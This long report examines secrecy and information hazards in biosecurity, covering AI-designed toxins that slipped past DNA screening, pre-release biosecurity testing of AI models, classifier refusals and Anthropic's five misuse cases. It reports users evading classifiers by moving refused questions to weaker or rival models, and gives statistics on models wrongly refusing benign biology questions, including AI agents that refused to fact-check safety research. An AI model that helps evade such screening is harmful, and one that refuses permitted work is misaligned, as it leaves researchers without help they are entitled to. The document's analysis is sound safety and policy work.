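Horvitz took an early paper on the finding to a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, held it up and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The researchers shared the paper with a few trusted contacts, but they couldn't keep the group very small because only the makers of the screening software could repair it.

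One of those people was Jacob Beal of the research company RTX BBN, who asked the others whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that they could include anyone who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This rule depends on a person's ability rather than on a clearance or a reputation for discretion. It works well for protein designers but doesn't help with a journal editor or government official who needs to understand the result and couldn't reproduce it.

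The team borrowed the rest of its procedure from computer security, where researchers keep a flaw confidential until somebody has fixed it. Several vendors could fix the flaw in this case, so Kaufman's objection to using that approach in biology, that there is no vendor to fix the flaw, did not apply. After ten months of confidential work on broader fixes, the team told the rest of the consortium about the flaw around July 2024. Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, said the members were grateful to hear about the problem and the solution together.

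### Outside biologists and AI companies

AI companies usually recruit biologists through contracts. One of the first firms they hired was Gryphon Scientific, a small American consultancy that had long advised the government on dangerous pathogens. In 2023 biosecurity experts, including Gryphon's, spent more than 150 hours probing an early version of Claude for Anthropic. Anthropic announced that the model could sometimes give expert-level answers, but it didn't publish the questions. Gryphon also helped write two sets of test questions that OpenAI was still using in 2025. Deloitte, which bought Gryphon's business in 2024, has written questions about biological weapons for Anthropic.

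An academic who signs a confidentiality agreement may be giving up a publication, while a government contractor is used to doing work that isn't published. The same agreement can cover both a company's trade secrets and dangerous biology, so outsiders can't tell whether a finding is being kept private for commercial reasons or because it is dangerous.

An AI company sometimes needs biologists to leave their results unpublished. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test that used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model had to predict whether each experiment would support a hypothesis, which is a fair test only if the answer isn't in its training data. Scientists benefit from publishing their results, but a published result is less useful as a test question.

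Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for its work on a recent OpenAI model:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
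| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary and the full report |

OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio found that an early version, with its separate biology filters switched off, refused only about 2% of requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all along, so the change added a second layer of protection. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release. But if SecureBio's final report had described a problem that took a month to fix, OpenAI would have had four days to decide whether to postpone the launch.

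Companies may also limit what testers can see, because someone with deep access could leak commercial secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense and security institute RUSI, says security concerns shouldn't hinder tests that matter for safety. It recommends standard levels of access and giving testers only as much as their task requires. This resembles the need-to-know rule, but RUSI uses it to give outsiders access.

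### What a clearance allows

A government tester with a clearance can read intelligence about weapons programs and use it to choose which tasks to test a model on. Test questions based on that intelligence may also be classified, so company staff without clearances couldn't read them, and the tester might have to report a worrying score without explaining it.

One solution is for cleared officials to produce material that uncleared people can use. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's engineers were allowed to see, and they used it to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. Officials could do the same for biology. The company would benefit from the intelligence but would have to trust that the list was sensible.

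Other groups avoid classified material. NTI (2026) describes a working group on biological tests of AI that uses only lawfully public information and high-level discussion, and checks every document against its information-handling rules before circulating it. Setting these rules at the start should prevent some of the arguments that Microsoft's team had at the end. But the group can't check whether the threats it discusses match what intelligence agencies know.

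### Writing questions and scoring answers

A realistic question about a biological weapon can reveal which problems an attacker needs to solve. It also stops being a good test if it ends up in a model's training data. Canada's AI safety institute therefore recommends "selective disclosure", according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's testing institute. Testers would explain the purpose and methods of a test but withhold its most sensitive data. Machine-learning researchers like to rerun each other's tests, but they have to accept these limits, partly because they also want to keep test questions out of training data.

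Many testers use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. In one GPT-6.2 test, the model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulation. Nick Sofroniew said that EvolutionaryScale, the startup behind the ESM3 protein model, also uses peaceful tasks to measure what its models can do. The substitutes are safer to publish, but people can disagree about how well they represent the dangerous tasks.

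AI safeguards can also hinder this research. When Turner asked AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity tests, nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, so he had to finish the checking himself.

Scoring is difficult because confirming which proteins are dangerous would mean making them. Horvitz and Wittmann never had their redesigned toxins made, so they used software to estimate which ones would still work. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that researchers can't make such proteins in a laboratory to "see if they're excellent weapons". Another participant, Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, suggested doing some risky experiments in government facilities under strict controls. These experiments would produce better evidence, but other countries might see them as weapons research, as some people saw the secret American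 projects that became public in 2001.

The format of a test can also change its result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

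### Two reviews with different outcomes

Before Microsoft and Twist released a preprint in December 2024, they consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts about what it should contain. Diggans told the workshop that these reviewers' opinions varied with their tolerance for risk, and that the most cautious had outsized influence because everyone had to be satisfied.

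Moderate reviewers would have the same effect if there were enough of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten reviewers independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a paragraph. If one objection is enough to remove it, the paragraph has a 35% chance of surviving (0.9¹⁰). This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most worried person decides instead of the least worried.

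EvolutionaryScale tested ESM3 itself, then asked outside experts whether the model made harm more likely or lowered barriers to misuse, and whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks. The experts agreed much more easily than Microsoft's reviewers did, perhaps because EvolutionaryScale had told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks.

The two groups of experts were also judging different things. EvolutionaryScale's were assessing a model already trained without millions of viral sequences, while Microsoft's were assessing a paper about how to defeat a safeguard. The narrower question may also have produced agreement by leaving out what people disagreed about. A question about only immediate risks excludes worries about what a model could do in combination with future tools. Such worries are often speculative, but somebody should consider them because release is permanent.

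A better procedure might keep the two kinds of risk separate. Reviewers would first say what a passage would let a reader do that they couldn't do already, and how soon. They would list longer-term worries separately and set a date to review the list. A reviewer who wanted to remove something would have to name the harm, and a small group would decide, so that no single person had a veto. Diggans similarly asked for a shared vocabulary for information hazards and "more formal norms around how we draw lines".

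Some evidence for this approach comes from later in the same project. Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the EA guidance on information hazards and also worked on the Microsoft study, said that the authors eventually asked what exactly they feared someone would do with each type of data, and whether publishing it would change the risk. As a result, they put a lot of information back into the final paper. By then the companies had also had more than a year to improve their software, so the change in procedure doesn't fully explain the decision. A research group could test the idea more directly by sending the same manuscript to two sets of reviewers with different instructions.

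### The settlement with Science

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the authors were trying to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. The peer reviewers had asked for some of the details the authors were withholding. In their 2003 statement, the journals had asked for both caution and reproducible detail, which left editors with the same conflict.

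Microsoft's team then built the kind of restricted access that the US government's biosecurity board had wanted for the H5N1 papers. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, and IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, holds the sensitive material in three tiers:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught
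- the computer code that produced them

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that applicants for access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material. The plan also allows IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and covers what happens if IBBIS closes. Alexanian said the committee expects to approve most people with a recognizable institution and a good reason. Rejected applicants get a list of the reasons and can dispute them.

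Each group got part of what it wanted. Biologists can repeat the work, though they have to ask first. Security officials got vetting and nondisclosure agreements, although a private committee does the vetting and nobody needs a security clearance. The public paper left out the most hazardous details, as the cautious reviewers wanted. Machine-learning researchers probably gave up the most, since they can't simply download the code and improve it.

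Managed access does little to stop an expert, because the experiment used open-source tools and Beal's group had assumed that some people could repeat it within hours. It does deny less skilled people a finished set of tools. It also required an endowment from Microsoft and more than a year of work by a dozen specialists. Wittmann hopes that other teams will need less time now that they have an example to follow.

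The most cautious reviewers may have underestimated how much publishing more would help persuade biologists. Alexanian said that protein designers who had signed the 2024 voluntary commitments found the study more convincing than earlier warnings, many of which had included little data. Withholding all the evidence makes it harder to persuade biologists who are skeptical because they haven't seen any.

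### What companies' reports leave out

AI companies make similar decisions every few months when they publish reports on new models. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' industry group, proposed three tiers for reporting biological tests. The tiers are meant to balance transparency against information and attention hazards.

That August, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more detailed standard, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests cover details such as how many questions a test had, who graded the answers and how human experts scored. A company can leave out a dangerous detail if it shows it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body.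 Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer rely on the company alone. The standard also asks companies to describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If Diggans's reviewers were typical, that description could be one of the most useful parts of a report.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with reports on three models from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write the standard, and they sent their judgments to the companies for comment. They considered 23 criteria. Between them, the reports met eight fully and another eight partly for at least one test, but no single test came close to that:

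| Report | Criteria at least partly met by its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | At least 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Some omissions had little to do with security. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, although it could have included human experts' scores without revealing any test questions. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level with them on the others, but the experts had taken a harder version of at least one test.

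None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They included no sample questions and didn't fully explain how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI had done in an earlier study. This seems a reasonable compromise for most tests, though perhaps not when the question itself contains the dangerous idea.

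These reports came out before the standard did, so the comparison shows how far companies had to go, not whether they later complied. Outside testers have started to follow a standard of their own. SecureBio checked its GPT-6.2 assessment against AEF-1, a set of rules for transparent independent testing. It also now repeats one of its tests after models are released, because a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, which a report written at launch can't show (SecureBio, *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026).

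In spring 2025 no company said clearly what combination of results would have changed its conclusion about a model's risk. At least this gap seems to have lasted, since Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

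## AI companies deciding which biology questions to answer

When a company decides that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it usually still sells the model but limits which biology questions the model will answer. Biologists use the same models to edit grant applications, analyze data and plan experiments, so these limits can interrupt their routine work.

### How companies limit biological help

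The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes ways to keep a model from learning dangerous biology, such as filtering its training data. Companies also train models to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detects a restricted topic, Anthropic sends the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

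Staff investigate the most worrying accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says its investigators work out what a user was doing, identify the person if they can, and ban the accounts. Scientists who receive free research credits are not exempt. Anthropic acts once an organization's rate of policy violations reaches a set threshold, and a virology laboratory would presumably reach it sooner than a group that doesn't study pathogens.

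Researchers can sometimes get fuller answers by showing who they are, where they work and why they need the help. Security officials would find this kind of vetting familiar, but many biologists would not. A university biosafety committee reviews a project before it starts and can question the scientist, whereas a classifier screens each message in moments, with little information about the laboratory it came from.

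### Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence from its own platform. The company described the users as working scientists and added, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld the names of their institutions and countries, partly to protect them.

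| Field | How the scientists used Claude | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application, and later editing of research documents | Blocked the application, but editing continued |
| Bird flu | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| Orthopoxviruses | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
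| Venoms | Computational research | Mostly did not block it |
| Toxins | Computational research and quarterly progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

The chikungunya application worried Anthropic because the work was planned at a military research institute. Investigators linked the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent another company's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

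In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that its weaker models had given mainly clerical help with a project in its very early stages. Opus 5 did far more of the work on the orthopoxvirus application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were specialists studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. A scientist in a permitted country could probably have continued similar work.

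Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", though some had notable dual-use potential. It concluded that institutions linked to "state actors of concern" were doing significant dual-use research and routinely evading its controls. It did not conclude that Claude had made a biological attack imminent, and it acknowledged that nobody can reliably tell what a user intends in such technical areas.

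The company argued that a sophisticated weapons program would disguise its work as innocent, and that even its scientists might not know the purpose. Most researchers in the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive work. This precedent supports the company's suspicion of innocent-looking questions, but the suspicion is hard to disprove because a hidden program and a public health laboratory could send Claude the same questions.

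### Alarm, doubt and headlines

The physician Céline Gounder titled a section of a newsletter about the report "I am very, very worried." She pointed out that no US law had required Anthropic to build its classifier or publish the cases. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins credited the company with catching and publishing the cases. But he called it bad news that these efforts were voluntary, and worse news that no government policy requires such checks.

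Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them was "not suspicious on its own". The term "public health threat" fits the viruses better than the toxins. He also noted that the US military pays for infectious disease research to protect its troops. To judge whether work belonged to a weapons program, he would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding, and other evidence that the country had such a program.

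Koblentz said that efforts to get around Anthropic's controls might indicate a secret program or only that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity also thought the users could be legitimate researchers seeking the help that American and European colleagues already had. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide their location, so hiding it is weak evidence of their purpose. The toxin researcher's request to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports is harder to explain as a way to get access, though a scientist might do that to protect unpublished work.

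Some news coverage left out Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the research was legitimate. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic never claimed. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quoted Anthropic's more careful wording, but the headline dropped it. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "potential plots" but explained the uncertainty, quoting Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who called it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Bettelheim and Owens quoted Anthropic's statement that the cases weren't evidence of an imminent threat.

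Even the word "blocked" is misleading, since the classifier stopped little or nothing in three of the five cases. Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion, because its introduction describes the whole report, which also covers spies and criminals, as being about "threat actors" who tried to use Claude "for malicious activity". Readers have to get well into the biology section to learn that Anthropic wasn't accusing these scientists of meaning harm.

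### Wrongly refused questions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and said it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it retrained its classifier, which reduced biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Students and doctors benefited most. The company still restricted virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

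*BioTIER*, released by SecureBio in July 2026, measured how often 52 models from ten developers answered biology questions they should have refused and how often they refused ones they should have answered. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the questions. The researchers thought models should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and answer the other 144. They put each question to each model ten times.

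Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the risky questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing the most. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. The other Claude models with the highest refusal rates on risky questions answered between 86% and 90% of the benign ones.

The researchers deliberately included harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as virology and biosafety, and Sonnet 4.6's wrong refusals were concentrated there. These figures therefore don't mean that it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions, but virologists and biosafety officers ask about those sensitive subjects every day.

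The benchmark may also understate the problem for specialists. Of the 398 risky questions, 149 concern biomedical work that the researchers think verified scientists should be able to ask about. *BioTIER* assumes an ordinary user, so it counts refusals of these questions as correct. Sonnet 4.6 answered so few of the 398 that it must have refused at least nine in ten of these 149. A virologist without special access would see those refusals as mistakes too.

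Safeguards can become stricter without blocking more harmless questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky questions in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while the number of benign questions it answered hardly changed. Over the same period, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on risky questions fell by 15 percentage points. A laboratory that relies on one of these models may find that it refuses a question in July that it answered in May, or the reverse.

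*BioTIER* scored only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or useful to an attacker. It also didn't test long conversations or languages other than English. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, and several AI companies helped pay for its development.

There is less evidence about how much work biologists lose to refusals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that its usual safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". The developer of the platform in the chikungunya case described academics as customers sensitive to blocked requests. Refusals also hinder people who work on safety, as Turner found when fact-checking a review of biosecurity tests.

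### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic concluded from its venom and toxin cases that a classifier can't both allow beneficial work and prevent harm when the same question could serve either purpose. It now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users, which check the person as well as the question.

OpenAI first offered its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). These customers had to be doing legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security controls. Some biodefense developers and government partners get the model free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should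 give defenders an advantage.

For its general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out these terms:

- The applicant must be an organization, and its research must fit its mission.
- OpenAI asks about controls against insider threats, including a named person who monitors them.
- The organization must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and, with an exception for some government bodies, cover certain legal costs if someone breaks the rules.
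- OpenAI can suspend access without a refund "in its sole discretion".

A drug company already has lawyers and security staff who can handle such terms. A small college might struggle, and a scientist with no organization can't apply.

Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was working with the US government on access to its Mythos models for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. It also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide. Applicants had to be principal investigators or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, and could then add the rest of their laboratory. Biologists and chemists with these subscriptions were still limited to Opus models.

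A researcher's country matters even more than their institution. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so a hospital virologist who monitors bird flu in any of these countries has no approved way to use it. Security officials may accept this in order to deny help to a hostile state. Many biologists would object that flu viruses cross borders and that the world depends on laboratories in these countries for early warning.

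*BioTIER* lists other weaknesses of vetting, including shared passwords, uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of checking intent as well as identity. If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the attacker had passed the vetting for a security clearance. Anthropic says vetted access requires it to keep some user data to detect misuse, which may put off laboratories with unpublished results or confidential patient records.

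### Company rules or public rules

Companies can act quickly. Anthropic rewrote its classifier in weeks, while a US government committee took more than two years to reject one proposal to study coronavirus mutations. Companies also see activity that governments can't. Until there is a law, someone has to decide what the companies' models should answer.

A company may also reasonably refuse many legitimate users in order to stop one attacker. Suppose hypothetically that a million people ask a model about biology and 100 of them want to cause harm. A classifier that stops 95% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else would stop 95 attackers and about 50,000 legitimate users, or more than 500 for each attacker. That might be worthwhile if the attackers could cause a pandemic, but if most of them could get the same help from another model, legitimate users would lose a tool for very little benefit.

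Some models in the *BioTIER* results refused almost nothing, which makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Public rules could set a minimum standard for every company, although an American law would have little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Critics of company control also point to conflicts of interest. The radio station WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the five cases. Anthropic also offers the trusted access it recommended. These interests are a reason to have someone else check the recommendation, though they don't make it wrong.

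SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model so that they could find and repair cybersecurity weaknesses in their systems. SecureBio says this worked "only because a single company chose to act responsibly", and calls for lasting arrangements for testing models and preparing defenses before release.

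*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report for GovAI by Sudarshan and Righetti, makes seven recommendations that could become a shared standard. Companies would test their safeguards on the same benchmarks and report how often they refuse harmless questions and how easily people can get past the safeguards. They would report separately on each version they offer, since a model's protections may differ between platforms. They would also explain how they will strengthen safeguards as models give more uplift, and how they respond to new findings. Vetted researchers would get wider access, with extra oversight to compensate.

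These reports would let a biologist compare companies and see which refuse too much. But Sudarshan and Righetti say current tests mostly examine the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring, which mattered a great deal in Anthropic's five cases. Their recommendations are also not binding.

A common standard would require agreement on which questions are dangerous. *BioTIER* proposes one way to decide, but its developers warn that if every company adopts the same rules, all of them may miss the same threat. Most of the 52 models tested already answered every question on one high-risk topic, which the researchers chose not to name for safety reasons.

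Public rules could also give scientists a right to know why a company turned them down and to appeal, as applicants for Microsoft's restricted toxin data already can.

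## Effects on recruitment and credibility

Rules on who may see information also affect who wants to work in biosecurity and whether outsiders believe the people who do. Most of the evidence is people's accounts of their own experience. The few available figures mainly count the people training programs have placed.

### The 80,000 Hours interviews

Some of the frankest complaints about secrecy come from anonymous experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours. The organization interviewed more than a dozen people it considered trustworthy and established, all mid-career or senior, on calls or in writing. It offered them anonymity so that they would speak candidly, and published 11 answers about information hazards almost a year later.

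| Expert | Main point |
|---|---|
| 1 | Talk about threats to win support for biodefense, but don't publish the sequences of new pandemic pathogens |
| 2 | Give researchers outside government a safe way to pass on dangerous findings |
| 3 | Tell more people, because small groups with similar backgrounds solve problems badly |
| 4 | Share information when it serves a goal, and don't set out to imagine attacks |
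| 5 | Explain how hard weapons are to make, since exciting stories are what attract attackers |
| 6 | Give security officials details, other biosecurity people a general account, and the public less |
| 7 | Be much less secretive |
| 8 | Don't write papers explaining how to misuse other papers |
| 9 | Publicize weaknesses that need political action, in a measured tone and with solutions |
| 10 | Share only with discreet people who can act |
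| 11 | Tell the public only what is absolutely necessary |

On a rough count, four experts (3, 5, 7 and 9) wanted more openness and three (8, 10 and 11) leaned toward caution. The others were in between.

When Expert 3 entered the field, they found it surprisingly hard to learn what problem it was trying to solve. They thought that obstructing people's work for reasons you can't disclose causes resentment and "some degree of ridicule". Expert 3 also met many early-career researchers outside EA who worried that someone might misuse their research. Some didn't know that anyone worked on the problem, and others lacked the contacts to enter the field.

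Expert 7 said that people can't set priorities without a detailed picture of the threat, and that this is worse for junior staff, who find it demoralizing. The expert added that secrets create "very unhealthy status hierarchies", and that a few people had used concern about information hazards to gain a lot of power. Expert 7 liked most of them, but had seen them make too many mistakes on subjects where it was possible to check their reasoning. The expert keeps their secrets anyway, to be cooperative and trustworthy.

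The cautious experts also worried about credibility and recruitment. Expert 10 warned that speakers who describe frightening, outlandish-sounding scenarios can lose their listeners' trust and may struggle to regain it. Expert 11 wanted biosecurity to recruit more experts but never to become a mass movement, and pointed out that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Expert 8 agreed that caution had caused "a lot of unpleasant side effects", but said that people are often protecting diplomatic relations instead of dangerous information. For example, a government may avoid accusing a country of having a weapons program because it wants to work with that country later.

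These interviews show that some well-placed people think secrecy is damaging the field, but not how many do. Even if only a tenth of biosecurity experts shared the complaints of Experts 3 and 7, a random sample of 11 would include at least two of them about 30% of the time. This sample wasn't random, and it left out people who gave up on the field or never got into it, who are the most relevant to recruitment.

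### Deference and the approved projects

The 2023 EA Forum post *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* described the problem from a more junior perspective. It quoted a biosecurity researcher who said some junior people fixate on a "gospel" of a few projects that seem approved and safe to think about. People kept asking this researcher whether they would work on protective equipment or germicidal ultraviolet light, although there were many other defenses to explore.

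One commenter had chosen to work on ultraviolet light partly to avoid keeping secrets, and wondered whether riskier subjects would have been more useful. The same person noted that junior researchers who can't publish their work can't prove their competence. Scientists in classified jobs have a similar problem. Another commenter, who ran an EA group, said that members with suitable backgrounds, including biologists and engineers, often dismissed biosecurity because they couldn't see what its experts were afraid of.

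The grantmaker at Effective Giving who blamed much of the secrecy on more ordinary obstacles thought organizations could openly discuss many subjects, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons, with little danger. The grantmaker admitted that Effective Giving itself still needed to become much more open.

The post's most serious claim was that secretive advocacy was "already leading to a backlash against EA in the biosecurity space". It attributed the claim to one of the author's mentors and gave no example of a backlash. It did mention a professor, sympathetic to EA's long-term concerns, who couldn't understand how people expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss. The philosopher David Thorstad later quoted the backlash claim on his blog. A reader who followed the quotation back to the post had found little evidence online and asked for details.

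Replying to a reader, Tessa Alexanian linked to several critics but said she would call their writing suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash. The reader pointed out that one of them, Filippa Lentzos, seemed to disagree with EA funders about which risks deserve attention, which is a different complaint from secrecy. Alexanian had also heard people object to treating health as a security issue. EA biosecurity staff often end up on the security side of that argument because they focus on deliberate attacks. Some of the hostility would probably remain even if EA groups published everything.

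### Justifying $40 billion of respirators

The post's example of a $40 billion stockpile of powered respirators shows how secrecy can weaken a request for money. The respirators last only about five years, so replacing them would cost roughly $8 billion a year, not counting storage. An official would reasonably ask what threat requires this and why ordinary masks wouldn't do, but advocates were reluctant to answer those questions in detail.

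By 2025 the main EA funder was asking for a much cheaper measure, elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. *The Four Pillars* favors these respirators and estimates the cost of protecting the workers who keep a country's power, water and hospitals running.

| | 2023 example | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Powered respirators | Elastomeric respirators |
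| People covered | 80 million worldwide | 40 million in one country |
| Price each | $500 | $50 |
| Total | $40 billion | $2 billion |
| Storage life | About 5 years | More than 10 years |
| Cost per year of storage life | $8 billion | Less than $200 million |

The cheaper masks would cost $4 billion for the original 80 million people. Advocates can justify that spending with a much less frightening scenario. They can also now cite the danger of mirror bacteria, which is already public.

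Some of the difficulty remains, because the cheaper masks let in about 1% of particles and powered ones about 0.01%, and whether that difference matters depends on the threat. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who wrote the proposal, is less confident that the cheaper masks would be enough for people working outdoors if mirror bacteria had contaminated the environment. However, he could explain this doubt in public, so officials can examine that part of the reasoning for themselves.

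### Thorstad's request for evidence

Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, asked senior effective altruists, including some in biosecurity, why they thought the risk of an existential biological catastrophe was high. They told him the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency or the CIA for independent evaluation, but they refused that too. One said they understood why he couldn't believe them without a detailed argument, and could accept that.

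In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) examined the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. He found that Ord listed laboratory accidents and past weapons programs but gave little argument connecting them to so high a number. He also objected that Ord described the size of the Soviet program without saying how far it was from producing a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle.

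The best answer to Thorstad comes from Bakerlee and Alexanian, who say they based their own priorities mostly on past weapons programs and gain-of-function research. They think such decisions rarely depend on the biological details of a future threat. If so, Thorstad already had most of the relevant evidence. That evidence is a good reason to take engineered pandemics seriously, but it doesn't justify an estimate like 1 in 30. If the public evidence is enough, it should support the estimate, and Thorstad argues that it does not.

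Refusing to involve the CIA is harder to defend, since its staff are used to keeping secrets. Bakerlee and Alexanian list government biodefense programs among those that might build a new weapon after hearing about it. That would explain the refusal, but if the group trusts neither the public nor the government, nobody outside it can check its reasoning.

Readers on the EA Forum found weaknesses in Thorstad's case too. One argued that a weapons program in 2085 would have far better technology than the Soviet one, so past failures are weak evidence about it. Others challenged his claim that most experts were deeply skeptical. One checked an earlier part of the series and found that it relied on a panel of four experts and two papers with seven authors in total. Another pointed out that he cited superforecasters who lowered their estimates during a tournament but left out the specialists, whose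 estimate rose from 0.7% to 1%. Many of the tournament's experts had attended EA events, so their view may not be typical either.

The discussion also showed that outsiders who have to guess what EA biosecurity involves can end up criticizing it for things it doesn't do. Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and had advised an EU country on biological issues for 13 years, said he had joined the forum because of its biosecurity section and struggled to see how it fitted with EA. He spent much of his comment criticizing the billions that the US had spent on anthrax research, and laboratories that keep dangerous agents to develop defenses. Jeff Kaufman replied that effective altruists generally opposed that kind of work too, though the two still disagreed about terrorism.

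### EA-funded fellows in Washington

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Horizon is a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

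A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest when fellows worked on subjects where their funder had policy interests. Critics also noted that Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in Anthropic, and feared that strict AI rules would protect the leading companies from competition.

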